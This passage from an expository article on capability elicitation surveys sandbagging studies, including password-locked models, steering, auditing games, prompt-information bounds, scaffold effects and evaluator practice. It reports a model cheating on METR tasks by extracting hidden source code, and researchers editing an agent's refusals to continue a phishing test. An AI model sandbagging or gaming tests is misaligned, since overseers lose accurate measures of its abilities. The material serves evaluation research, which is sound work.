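The difference matters because the model unlocks abruptly once the activity along v passes a threshold. In one small model, this activity was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked, and accuracy jumped at roughly +31. Adding 40 to the locked value would give only +12, which leaves the model locked, while setting the value to 68 unlocks it.

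On eleven password-locked models, this method recovered 94 to 101% of the difference between the scores with and without the password. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103%. On three of the original models from *The Elicitation Game*, the method recovered 94%, 99% and only 44%.

To find v and t\*, Le and colleagues recorded the locked models' activity with the password present, but someone testing an unfamiliar model would not have the password. Without it, they recovered only about 28% of the hidden ability in a test on hazardous knowledge. The experiment therefore shows that steering can unlock such a model, but an evaluator would first have to get some honest answers in another way.

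Steering worked poorly on circuit-broken models. On one the researchers built themselves, steering recovered nothing, and even fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. On the original circuit-broken model, steering seemed to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at the answer letter. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

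### A control that never had the ability

A method that raises a locked model's score may have taught the model something new instead of unlocking a hidden ability. This is a particular risk with fine-tuning. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical before training, so the starting score doesn't help to tell the two cases apart.

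The solution is to apply the same method to a second model that never had the ability. Suppose a locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and fine-tuning on ten examples raises its score without the password to 56%. A control model also starts at 20% and is fine-tuned on the same ten examples.

| Control's score afterwards | Control's gain | Extra gain of the locked model | Likely explanation |
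|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3 points | 33 points | The examples mostly unlocked an existing ability |
| 40% | 20 points | 16 points | They did some of both |
| 56% | 36 points | 0 points | They taught the ability |

The subtraction assumes that both models learn equally well from the examples. A small, weak control might learn less than the locked model would have, so some of what the locked model newly learned would be mistaken for elicitation. The ideal control would have the same size and general training as the locked model and lack only the ability in question. Such a control is hard to create for programming but easy for an artificial task. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch to apply 32 invented functions to strings of numbers, with 16 of the functions locked. A control could be trained the same way, but without any examples of those 16.

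Another check was to fine-tune locked models on the weak model's own answers. These answers show none of the hidden skill, but training on them slightly raised scores on two of the four main tasks. Some of the unlocking may therefore happen because fine-tuning disturbs the lock, whatever the examples contain. The effect was too small to explain the main results.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, comes nearest to the full control. One team prepared five models, two locked and three harmless, and another team had to work out which were which. The second team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts. One locked model improved less under these prompts than some harmless models, and some apparently irrelevant prompts also raised harmless models' scores. The team relied mainly on prompting and reading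 the models' answers, and classified only one of the five correctly.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of both locked models. But it also added 10 points to one harmless model's score on hard science questions and to an ordinary Llama model's score on reasoning tasks. A 10-point gain is therefore weak evidence of hidden ability. The harmless and Llama models weren't perfect controls, since they may have had some latent ability that nobody had planted.

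Two results from the same study show how teaching a model can be mistaken for eliciting a hidden capability. In noughts and crosses, one demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so the model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. In a set of hacking exercises, the password raised one locked model's score by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by about 35. Without the password for comparison, a tester might have attributed the whole gain from the demonstration to deliberate hiding.

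### Do planted locks resemble real ones?

The main objection to these experiments, which Greenblatt and colleagues raise themselves, is that real models may fail to show abilities for quite different reasons. A locked model can follow one simple rule about a password, while a real model's failure may depend on its context in complicated ways. Researchers also train the locked model to do the task well whenever the password is present, so the skill may be unusually easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues think their results are less informative about accidental failures of prompting than about deliberate sandbagging.

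One reply is that the results hold under some changes to the lock. Small models locked from the start of training could still be unlocked, though this took two to four times as many examples. Replacing the password with a change of language and notation made little difference. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested, in varied wording, that it was being tested. The model's accuracy was 85% without such a cue and 4% with one, and their steering method recovered 99% of the difference.

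Other results support the objection. When Le and colleagues trained a similar model to hide its ability while writing freely, steering failed in three out of four runs. A direction they found in models prompted to answer badly recovered almost none of the hidden ability in models with a fine-tuned lock. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) extends the comparison to 48 locked models with four kinds of lock, but somebody designed all of those locks too.

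Even when models are simply told to underperform, prompting has varied effects. Niyigaba and colleagues gave ordinary models a reason to answer wrongly and told them to do so. Adding five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

Success at finding a deliberately hidden ability is useful but limited evidence that an elicitation method works. If a method can't find an ability known to be there, it deserves little trust when it finds nothing in a new model. Even a method that finds every deliberately hidden ability may miss one that is hidden in another way. Failure on a circuit-broken model is also ambiguous, because circuit breaking may be harder to overcome than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model.

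### Two cases without a planted lock

*Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) looked for ideas that models know but don't normally write. The study asked GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for short stories and practical advice about ten kinds of problem, such as a conflict or a shortage. None of the 300 responses solved the problem through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or anything else without a cause. When asked directly for examples of such solutions, the models gave them in 80 to 87% of attempts.

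The models could produce something that never appeared in 300 ordinary responses. But it was only mildly hidden, because stating the task plainly was enough to reveal the knowledge. Listing miracles also differs from putting one in a story, which most writers would avoid too. One person classified all the responses and counted doubtful cases as having a cause, which makes the count of zero less striking.

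In the other study, *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) tried to hide models' abilities with a prompt. They told three small reasoning models to act as people at six levels of education, from kindergarten pupil to university teacher, then asked them 1,568 multiple-choice questions from school exams. The table shows how often each model correctly answered questions that should have been too hard for its role.

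| Instruction | Gemma-4-E4B | Qwen3.5-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The role alone, such as "You are a kindergarten student" | 84.4% | 89.8% | 81.1% |
| The role, and a ban on knowledge beyond it | 51.9% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| The role, and an order to answer "idk" to anything beyond it | 37.2% | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| The role, its limits, and a prefilled reminder of them | 49.8% | 52.7% | 24.9% |

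When given only the role, the models often sounded like a child but still solved problems meant for 18-year-olds. Stricter instructions hid much of this ability in Gemma and Qwen but almost none in OLMo. Only the prefilled reminder worked on OLMo, and it also cut the model's accuracy on questions that suited the role from 88% to 51%. Prefilling recovered hidden knowledge from three of the four locked Mistral models, but it can also suppress knowledge a model would otherwise show. Evaluators who get a low score have to consider whether their prompt caused it.

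## Measuring how much information a prompt supplies

A prompt can also make a model look stronger than it is. A prompt that asks for a proof and includes the finished proof leaves the model almost nothing to do, while "Check your answer" reveals none of the solution. To measure the hints between these extremes, it helps to start with what a prompt could do with no limits on its content.

### Prompts as programs

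A prompt can leave out the answer but contain a complete method for finding it. In an extreme case, *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) uses a language model as the processor of a computer. A model can't run every program by itself because it can read only a limited amount of text at once, so Schuurmans connected Flan-U-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, to an external memory without changing the weights.

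The system simulated a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time, following a fixed table of rules. A universal one can run any program if the tape contains a description of it. Schuurmans chose a machine with two symbols, 0 and 1, and 15 states, each with its own rules. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol as it is and moves one cell to the right. It then stays in state A if the symbol was 1 and switches to state B if it was 0. Each step went like this:

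1. A short program took the prompt for the current state from memory and inserted the symbol from the current cell.
2. The model received this prompt, which contained worked examples of "if" statements, the two possible updates and the condition for choosing between them.
3. The model wrote out the update that applied.
4. The program stored the new symbol, moved along the tape and loaded the prompt for the next state.

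With 15 states and two symbols, only 30 situations can arise, so Schuurmans could verify the simulation by checking the model's output in each. The system can run any program, given enough time and memory. But the model only chooses between two lines of text and copies one, and a table with 30 entries could replace it.

The short program also performs some of the computation. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) treats this as a weakness of Schuurmans's result and argues that a language model doesn't need an external memory to be universal.

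Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a similar result using only a model and a prompt. They designed a single Transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with fixed weights, and showed that for every function a computer can calculate, some prompt makes the model calculate it.

The prompt is a program in a language of 23 tokens. For example, a program that moves right along a tape until it reaches a 0 needs three instructions: move right, go back to the first instruction if the current cell contains a 1, and stop. That takes seven tokens, including markers for the beginning and end. If the next three cells contain 1, 1 and 0, the model's chain of thought records a move and a jump back for each 1, then a move, a jump condition that isn't met, and a stop for the 0. From this record, the model can always determine its position and what is on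 the tape. It needs the record because a Transformer that has to answer immediately can't determine whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of 1s.

The prompt supplies the method for computing a function, and the model carries it out. The prompt can't list all the answers, because it is finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs. The model can't have memorised all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them too.

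### Why "some prompt works" is too weak a test

If a model counts as having an ability whenever some prompt makes it succeed, then Qiu and colleagues' model would have every ability that a computer program could have, although nobody trained it to do anything. So we can't use this test to find out which tasks a model is good at.

The test is even easier to pass on a single problem. In principle, a much weaker model could have printed a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture before July 2026, if the prompt had asked it to copy three pages of text and then supplied the proof. Nobody could have written that prompt at the time, so a useful test has to limit the prompt, for example by its length, by what its author knew or by how much searching it took to find.

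The theorems also don't show that some prompt could make a commercial chatbot do anything. Qiu and colleagues designed their model's weights by hand and assumed exact arithmetic. A trained model makes occasional mistakes, which add up over a long calculation, as they did in BabyAGI's loop. Schuurmans used a trained model but needed it to make only 30 simple choices reliably. Neither result limits how long the prompt or the calculation may need to be, or explains how to find the prompt for a problem that nobody can solve.

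### Prompts of practical length

A hard prompt is ordinary text, whereas a soft prompt consists of adjustable numbers fed directly into the model. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no model can solve every possible task by hard prompting alone if the prompt can grow only at a moderate rate with the length of the answers and one prompt must serve for all the questions in a task. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' theorem, which lets the prompt be as long as the program requires.

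Counting shows why some limit of this kind must exist. A bit is a choice between two equally likely options, so 100 bits can distinguish 2^100 possibilities. If a model always responds to the same text in the same way, a 100-bit prompt can lead it to at most 2^100 different sets of answers. But 1,000 yes-or-no questions have 2^1000 possible sets of answers, so almost all of them are out of reach. The tasks people care about are unusual because their answers follow rules, and a short prompt can be enough to indicate a rule the model has already learned.

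Yu and colleagues also found that prompts can be too short or too long. A model that can't solve a task with long answers will, with high probability, still fail when given a prompt much shorter than the answers, because the prompt has little effect on the later part of the output. If the prompt is much longer than the answers, the model tends to give the same answer, taken from the prompt, to every question with the same length and last token. Making the prompt's length roughly proportional to the length of the answers can avoid both problems.

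These results don't reliably predict how a short prompt affects a trained model on a familiar task. The two-token "Okay" opening greatly improved Olmo's accuracy on mathematics problems, even though the responses averaged thousands of tokens. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns tasks that the model can't do without a prompt, because Olmo could already solve many of the problems.

Finding a good prompt is hard too. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. This means that a computer can check a proposed prompt quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Real searches may be easier than the worst case, but a tester who has tried many prompts without success can't conclude that none would work.

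A prompt that works on a few questions may fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues showed that a prompt's results carry over only if the number of test questions is larger than roughly the length of the prompt. A prompt of several hundred tokens that someone has adjusted until it works on ten questions may therefore suit only those ten.

### Information that only identifies the task

Some of the information in a prompt specifies the task without helping the model solve it. In the 24 puzzle, for example, any solver would need the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8. A measure of how much a prompt helped should count only the information it adds to a clear statement of the task.

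Mguni and colleagues divide a prompted model into an interpreter and a solver, which makes it possible to calculate how much error an unclear statement causes. In their example of patients who rate their pain from 1 to 10, a rating conveys at most 3.3 bits. If the true severity is a number between 0 and 1, each rating covers a range 0.1 wide, and the best estimate is the middle of that range. The typical error is then about 0.03, however capable the solver is. Photographs and longer descriptions could reduce this error, but only if the system preserves the information in them when it converts them into its internal form.

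The loss can be much larger when many tasks are possible. Specifying one of 1,024 equally likely tasks takes 10 bits. If a user can send only one of 16 messages, which carries at most 4 bits, even a perfect solver would do the right task at most 16 times out of 1,024, or 1.6% of the time. Its low score would be due to the limit on messages, not a lack of skill.

Mguni and colleagues also prove that a system can understand a task perfectly and still give the wrong output because of a restriction. In their example, a safety rule caps the probability that a medical system can assign to a patient needing urgent care. If the true probability is above the cap, adding information to the prompt can't correct the estimate.

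### Counting what training adds

Researchers have made more progress in measuring how much information fine-tuning supplies. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limits how many of a model's parameters training can change. It again measures the share of a performance gap recovered, here the gap between the pretrained model's score and its score after full fine-tuning.

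| Numbers trained | Share of the gap recovered | Maximum information, at 32 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100, chosen at random | Up to 50% | 40 to 400 bytes |
| Thousands to tens of thousands | 95% | About 4 kilobytes and upwards |

In plain text, 400 bytes is only about 65 words. That seems too little information to contain a new skill, so most of the skill was probably in the other weights. Across different tasks and model families, the share recovered followed a logistic (S-shaped) curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

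This result doesn't directly measure what a prompt supplies, because a changed weight affects every token the model processes, while a prompt can act only as text. The experiments recovered at most 50% with so few numbers, so some tasks needed more numbers to recover that much.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* measures the information itself. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its surprise at that answer is −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 means a surprise of 1 bit, and 1/16 means 4 bits. The calculation has three steps:

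1. Before training on each example, record the model's surprise at the correct answer.
2. After training on all n examples, measure its average surprise on new ones.
3. Add up the recorded surprises and subtract n times that average.

The result is the excess description length. Suppose two models both start at 4 bits of surprise and end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples. One drops to 0.1 bits after the first example, and the other improves steadily.

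| | Total surprise during training | 100 × final surprise | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after one example | 13.9 bits | 10 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Improves steadily | 205 bits | 10 bits | 195 bits |

The two models look alike both before and after training, but the first took in 3.9 bits of information and the second took in 195, or 50 times as much. The smaller figure suggests that the example only identified something the first model could already do, while the larger one suggests that the second model was learning a skill. When researchers shuffled the labels at random, so that there was nothing to learn, the measure fell to nearly zero.

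In a more direct test, the researchers first taught a model a skill in one form, such as multiplication written with the usual symbol, then fine-tuned it on a related task. This reduced the information the model needed for the new task by a factor of about 10 to 100, which is good evidence that the measure reflects what a model already knows. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same pattern on tasks including science questions and reading comprehension. A few bits in a single example could often elicit much of an existing ability, while teaching a new ability to a similar level took orders of magnitude more bits.

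If a model could respond to a task in 16 ways and only one fits an example, the example eliminates the other 15 and so provides 4 bits of information. *Excess Description Length* argues that even a yes-or-no label can provide many bits in this way. A surprising label can, but the average gain over the possible labels is at most one bit. A worked solution is longer and can rule out far more at once, which fits the finding that one solved programming problem was often enough to unlock a password-locked model.

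The same information can also have different effects on different models. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* describes fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Instruct on only 29 examples of reasoning by DeepSeek-R1. The version with 32 billion weights recovered a substantial amount of reasoning ability. The versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved little or got worse at solving problems, even though they became better at predicting similar text. Excess description length measures prediction, so by this measure the small models could appear to have learned something useful.

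### Hints that a model could have written itself

A hint can be measured in a similar way, by how surprising the model finds it. The bound that follows is elementary probability and doesn't come from any of these papers. Suppose a model that has been asked to suggest a hint for a problem writes a particular one with probability 2^−b. In other words, the hint contains b bits for this model. Suppose also that the model solves the problem with probability q once it has the hint. If it now writes its own hint and continues from there,

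chance of success ≥ q × 2^−b

The right-hand side is the chance that the model writes this hint and then succeeds. Other hints might also work, so the true chance of success can be higher.

A hint that names one of 16 standard methods, such as "Try induction" in the olympiad experiment, contains 4 bits if the model is equally likely to suggest each method. If the model succeeds half the time with the hint, it will succeed without it at least once in 32 attempts on average. In 100 attempts, it has a 96% chance of at least one success. A person who supplied this hint saved the model some searching, but a program that could check solutions could have replaced that person with little compute.

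A hint that contains the key construction of a proof might supply 300 bits, which is the total for 100 tokens if the model gives each one a probability of 1 in 8. With q again at one half, the bound is about 2.5 × 10^−91. The model would need more attempts to write that exact hint on its own than there are atoms in the observable universe. If the model succeeds only with this hint, whoever wrote the hint deserves most of the credit for finding the solution.

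| | Names one of 16 methods | Gives the key construction |
|---|---|---|
| Information in the hint | 4 bits | 300 bits |
| Chance of success with the hint | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guaranteed chance without it | 1/32 | About 2.5 × 10^−91 |

The model may still have been able to find the construction, because the tiny figure is only a lower bound on its chance of doing so. There are usually many ways to express an idea, and their probabilities add up. If 2^280 equally likely texts conveyed the same construction, the chance of writing one of them would be 2^−20, or about one in a million. The construction would then account for only 20 bits, and the choice of wording for the other 280.

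Feedback can also make a long hint much easier to find. Suppose the 300 bits consist of 75 choices among 16 options, and a checker can confirm each choice before the model makes the next. Random guessing would then take an average of 16 × 75 = 1,200 tries. Without the checker, the model would have to get all 75 right at once. This is one reason an agent that gets a score after every experiment can make progress on problems that would be hopeless with only a single verdict at the end.

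The bound can also be used to calculate the minimum information in a hint from how much it improves the success rate. If a model succeeds 1% of the time when it writes its own hints and 64% of the time with a particular hint, that hint must contain at least log₂(64) = 6 bits. The model would write that hint itself at most 1 time in 64, because otherwise it would succeed more than 1% of the time with its own hints.

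A single prompt used for a whole test may supply very little information about each question. Kojima and colleagues chose "Let's think step by step" from 16 candidates, so their choice could have conveyed at most 4 bits about the answers to the entire test. Choosing one of 16 methods separately for each of 500 problems could convey up to 2,000 bits, which is twice as much as the full answer key to 500 multiple-choice questions with four options contains.

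### Useless bits and rare ideas

The number of bits in a hint doesn't measure how useful it is. A random string of 90 digits contains about 299 bits but doesn't help solve anything. "The statement is true" contains at most one bit if the model thinks the statement is equally likely to be true or false, yet it would have stopped one system in First Proof's second round from spending its whole attempt on disproving a true statement. Comparing success rates with and without a hint shows whether it helped, while the number of bits shows how hard the hint would have been for the model to produce.

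A short prompt can also point to a rare idea. OpenAI's cycle double cover prompt was long but hardly mentioned the final construction. One sentence naming the 1983 paper to which Thomas Bloom traced the main ideas might have revealed much more. If the model had learned of 16 million papers and assigned each the same probability of helping, that sentence would have supplied about 24 bits. Counting its words would greatly underestimate how much it revealed. The bit count is a better measure, but 24 bits is still small compared with the contents of the paper, which the model would need to have learned already.

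Whether to count such a hint as elicitation is a matter of judgement. The idea was in the model's training data, so the prompt didn't have to supply it. But the author of the prompt knew where to look, which can be the hardest part of solving a research problem. The bound measures only how much searching the author saved the model, which for 24 bits is about 16 million guesses.

The number of bits in a hint also depends on the model and on the rest of the prompt. Suppose a model would normally try a certain method once in 1,000 attempts, so that a hint naming it contains about 10 bits. If a general instruction to explore unusual approaches raises this to once in 16, the same hint contains only 4 bits. The instruction makes the model about 60 times more likely to try the method, even though it includes no knowledge of the problem. A stronger model might try the method half the time without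 any instruction, so the hint would contain only 1 bit for that model.

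## How evaluators allow for prompting when they measure a model

People who test a model before its release often want to know what it can't do, which is much harder to establish than what it can. If a model breaks into a test server without cheating or being given the method in its prompt, the tester knows that it can do this in that set-up. If it fails, the tester knows only that those prompts, tools and computing budget weren't enough. The model lacks the ability only if no reasonable prompt or scaffold would let it succeed, and nobody can try them all.

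### From the 2023 agent tests to METR's experiment

The Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, ran some of the first tests of this kind. Its evaluation team later became the independent organisation METR. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested whether an agent could earn money, acquire computing power, install copies of itself and change its approach when a plan failed. They built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them 12 tasks, from finding a password on a computer to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part.

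The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In one phishing attempt, the agent researched a different person with the same name. The model also refused ten times during that attempt, so the researchers edited its text and let it continue from there. For example, they replaced a sentence refusing the task with one promising to plan how to do it. The edits contained nothing about how to do the task, so the researchers could test the model's ability rather than its willingness.

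Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model". Someone else could fine-tune the same model, write a better scaffold or build tools for it. They recommended that a risk assessment consider the most powerful agent anyone might build from a model.

In March 2024, METR tried to estimate how much more powerful such an agent might be. It gave agents 195 tasks, such as repairing a server or answering hard science questions, with up to 500,000 tokens for each. It built four scaffolds of increasing complexity:

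| Scaffold | What it provided |
|---|---|
| Basic | A short prompt, and the ability to run Python and system commands |
| Chat | OpenAI's own format for messages and tool calls |
| All tools | Extra tools for reasoning, editing files, browsing and viewing images, with adjusted prompts |
| All tools and a reward model | Eight possible actions at each step, from which a model trained on human ratings chose one |

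With the basic scaffold, the GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. OpenAI's post-training therefore helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR's own improvements to the scaffold raised the score from 30% to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant. AutoGPT and another public scaffold did noticeably worse than the basic one with the same model, so a poorly chosen scaffold can also make a model score below its ability.

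METR thought its results could overstate or understate the possible gains. The measured effect of post-training may be too large, because METR spent only a day or two finding a good prompt for the base model. It had also chosen some of the tasks because a similar agent sometimes succeeded at them, which could exaggerate the differences between agents. But larger gains may be possible, because METR left many obvious techniques untried and could not fine-tune GPT-4 with full access to its weights. Dangerous tasks might also leave more room for improvement, since OpenAI had probably trained less on them.

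*Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR as showing that elicitation makes a much larger difference than the model version. METR's numbers don't support such a strong claim. They also come from obsolete models, and developers now routinely train models for agentic work.

### What the agent loop adds now

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) has 341 tasks from advanced mathematics. Each gives the model a theorem written in the proof language Lean and a textbook's proof in ordinary language. The model has to write a proof that Lean accepts, including any definitions and intermediate results that Lean's library lacks. The budget is up to $200 per task.

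On the 230 tasks with a single gap to fill, the researchers also tested the model without the agent loop. It received the same material but had to answer in one response, without running Lean or revising its work.

| Model | One response | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 230 | 163 of 230 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3 of 230 | 148 of 230 |

A tester who used only single responses would have concluded that these models could hardly write such proofs. Most of the difference seems to come from running Lean. On a smaller set of 72 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 with all its tools, but only 4 when it kept the loop and could not run Lean. Gemini solved 36 to 38 with all its tools and 1 without Lean.

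Changing the scaffold mattered much less. Claude Opus 5 solved 218 of the 341 tasks in Claude Code and 211 in the researchers' own loop. It solved 20 tasks only in Claude Code and 13 only in the researchers' loop, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 18 of those 20 tasks, the model took the same mathematical approach in both scaffolds but stopped early in the researchers' loop. On one theorem, it wrote 442 lines in that loop and left the central part unfinished, while in Claude Code it wrote 1,740 lines and completed the proof.

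The researchers' scaffold already included a prompt against giving up. If a model reported failure before using a tenth of its budget, the scaffold usually sent it a message that it had "not worked hard enough" and should continue. The table compares the final scores with the scores the models would have received if the researchers had stopped each run at its first report of failure.

| Model | Stopped at the first report of failure | Told to continue |
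|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 269 | 281 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 184 | 201 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 141 | 180 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 138 | 179 |

This prompt contains no mathematics, yet it moved DeepSeek and Gemini from below Claude Opus 4.8 to well above it. Opus 4.8 had to continue on 134 tasks and didn't solve any of them. An evaluator who gives every model the same prompt may therefore bring out much more of one model's ability than another's.

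Lowering the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons, also had uneven effects. It cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 201 to 114 but left Claude Fable 5's at 181. Removing the textbook's proof lowered Opus 5's score only from 204 to 200, even though the proof seems like a much bigger hint than an instruction to keep working. Arnal and colleagues think current models already know enough mathematics to do without the proof.

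### How much scaffolds matter elsewhere

Other studies report scaffold effects of different sizes, partly because they use different tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. But the scaffold did affect token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, so a tight token limit might have led to different scores.

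*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, a test of web browsing. The web browsing estimate is very uncertain, ranging from almost 0 to 0.58, but even at 0.58 the scaffold could easily change which model looks best.

Some apparent scaffold effects are partly luck. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on a customer service test from 0.667 to 0.400, a difference of 4 tasks out of 15. When the researchers reran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with nothing changed, its score moved by 2 tasks.

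Scaffolds may matter less for stronger models. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published scores on software tasks. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. One exception is Grok 4, which gained 14 to 16 percentage points on a similar test when it ran in its developer's own scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*.

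### How much of a score comes from the prompt's wording

These studies change tools and budgets as well as text. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) changed only the text. They used ten prompts to ask 12 models for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. They scored the ideas for originality with an automatic system and counted the ideas in each response.

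| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeating the same prompt with the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

For originality, the prompt mattered almost as much as the model. The prompts' 36% share can't be assumed to apply to performance in general, because the study used one task with one object and the share depends on which prompts the researchers chose. Some prompts told the model to act as a highly creative person or to avoid generic ideas, which partly reveals what the scoring system rewards. Ten prompts with only small differences in wording would probably have produced a lower figure.

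The last row shows that a third of the variation in the number of ideas came from rerunning the same prompt, so a tester who runs each prompt only once could easily mistake luck for the effect of better wording.

### When the model cheats

Persistence can also lead a model to look for ways around the task. In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests.

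The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate those capabilities, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out removes several of the longest tasks, which provide most of the information about a model this strong. METR instead concluded from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

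METR believes that the wording of the task and the scaffold's prompts can also change how often a model cheats. An evaluator who demands success more forcefully may therefore get more real solutions and more false ones. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends reading the logs of what the agent did, and gives examples of agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs. Logs can also reveal unfair failures. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, two scaffolds used a different version of a program than the grader did, which caused 13 attempts to fail.

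### How the UK AI Security Institute elicits capabilities

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a checklist for its elicitation experiments. Researchers choose a baseline, run a small pilot study, look for obvious failures they can fix and then work through the known prompting techniques. They also try tools, agent scaffolds, repeated attempts and groups of models that criticise each other. They report what didn't help as well as what did, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures.

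The institute varies the methods to represent different attackers. A criminal with little technical skill may only be able to write ordinary prompts, while a well-funded group could build a scaffold and pay for many parallel runs. One model can therefore have a relevant score for each kind of attacker.

The token budget can matter as much as the prompt. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack, "The Last Ones", would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that models solved about 8% of the institute's hacking tasks only when they had more than 10 million tokens. A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the most important for safety.

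AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it tracks their progress in hacking. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the limit keeps results comparable, and that without it the success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. The capped score is useful for comparing this year's models with last year's, but it doesn't show the most a model can do.

Searching for a good prompt can also make a score too high. Suppose an evaluator tries 30 prompts on the same 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy with each is 50%. Chance moves each score by about 5 percentage points, so if the results vary independently, the best of the 30 will score about 60% on average. On new questions, that prompt would score about 50%.

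The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets. Evaluators use the first two to five questions to explore how the model behaves, then 70 to 80% of the questions to improve the prompt and settings. They keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score and don't look at them until then. The network, which includes AISI and bodies from nine other countries or regions, calls ignoring this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

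### When a failure supports a claim of safety

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model can't break into a company's network without human help. The evaluators give the model a set of simpler hacking exercises and try everything they know, but it still fails. This supports the developer's claim only if four things are true:

1. A model that could carry out the real attack would also pass the exercises.
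2. The evaluators are at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and have at least as much time, money and access.
3. The model is not underperforming for a reason that the evaluators' methods leave in place.
4. Nothing that matters changes after the test, or the evaluators repeat it when something does.

One way to judge whether the evaluators are good enough is to compare their numbers and resources with those of the people who might misuse the model. A hundred full-time testers can probably outdo a lone criminal, even though both can use the same published techniques. They can't outdo everyone who might work on a model with public weights, and those people will have years to invent better methods. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict the model if the results become worrying, but it can't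 take back weights it has made public.

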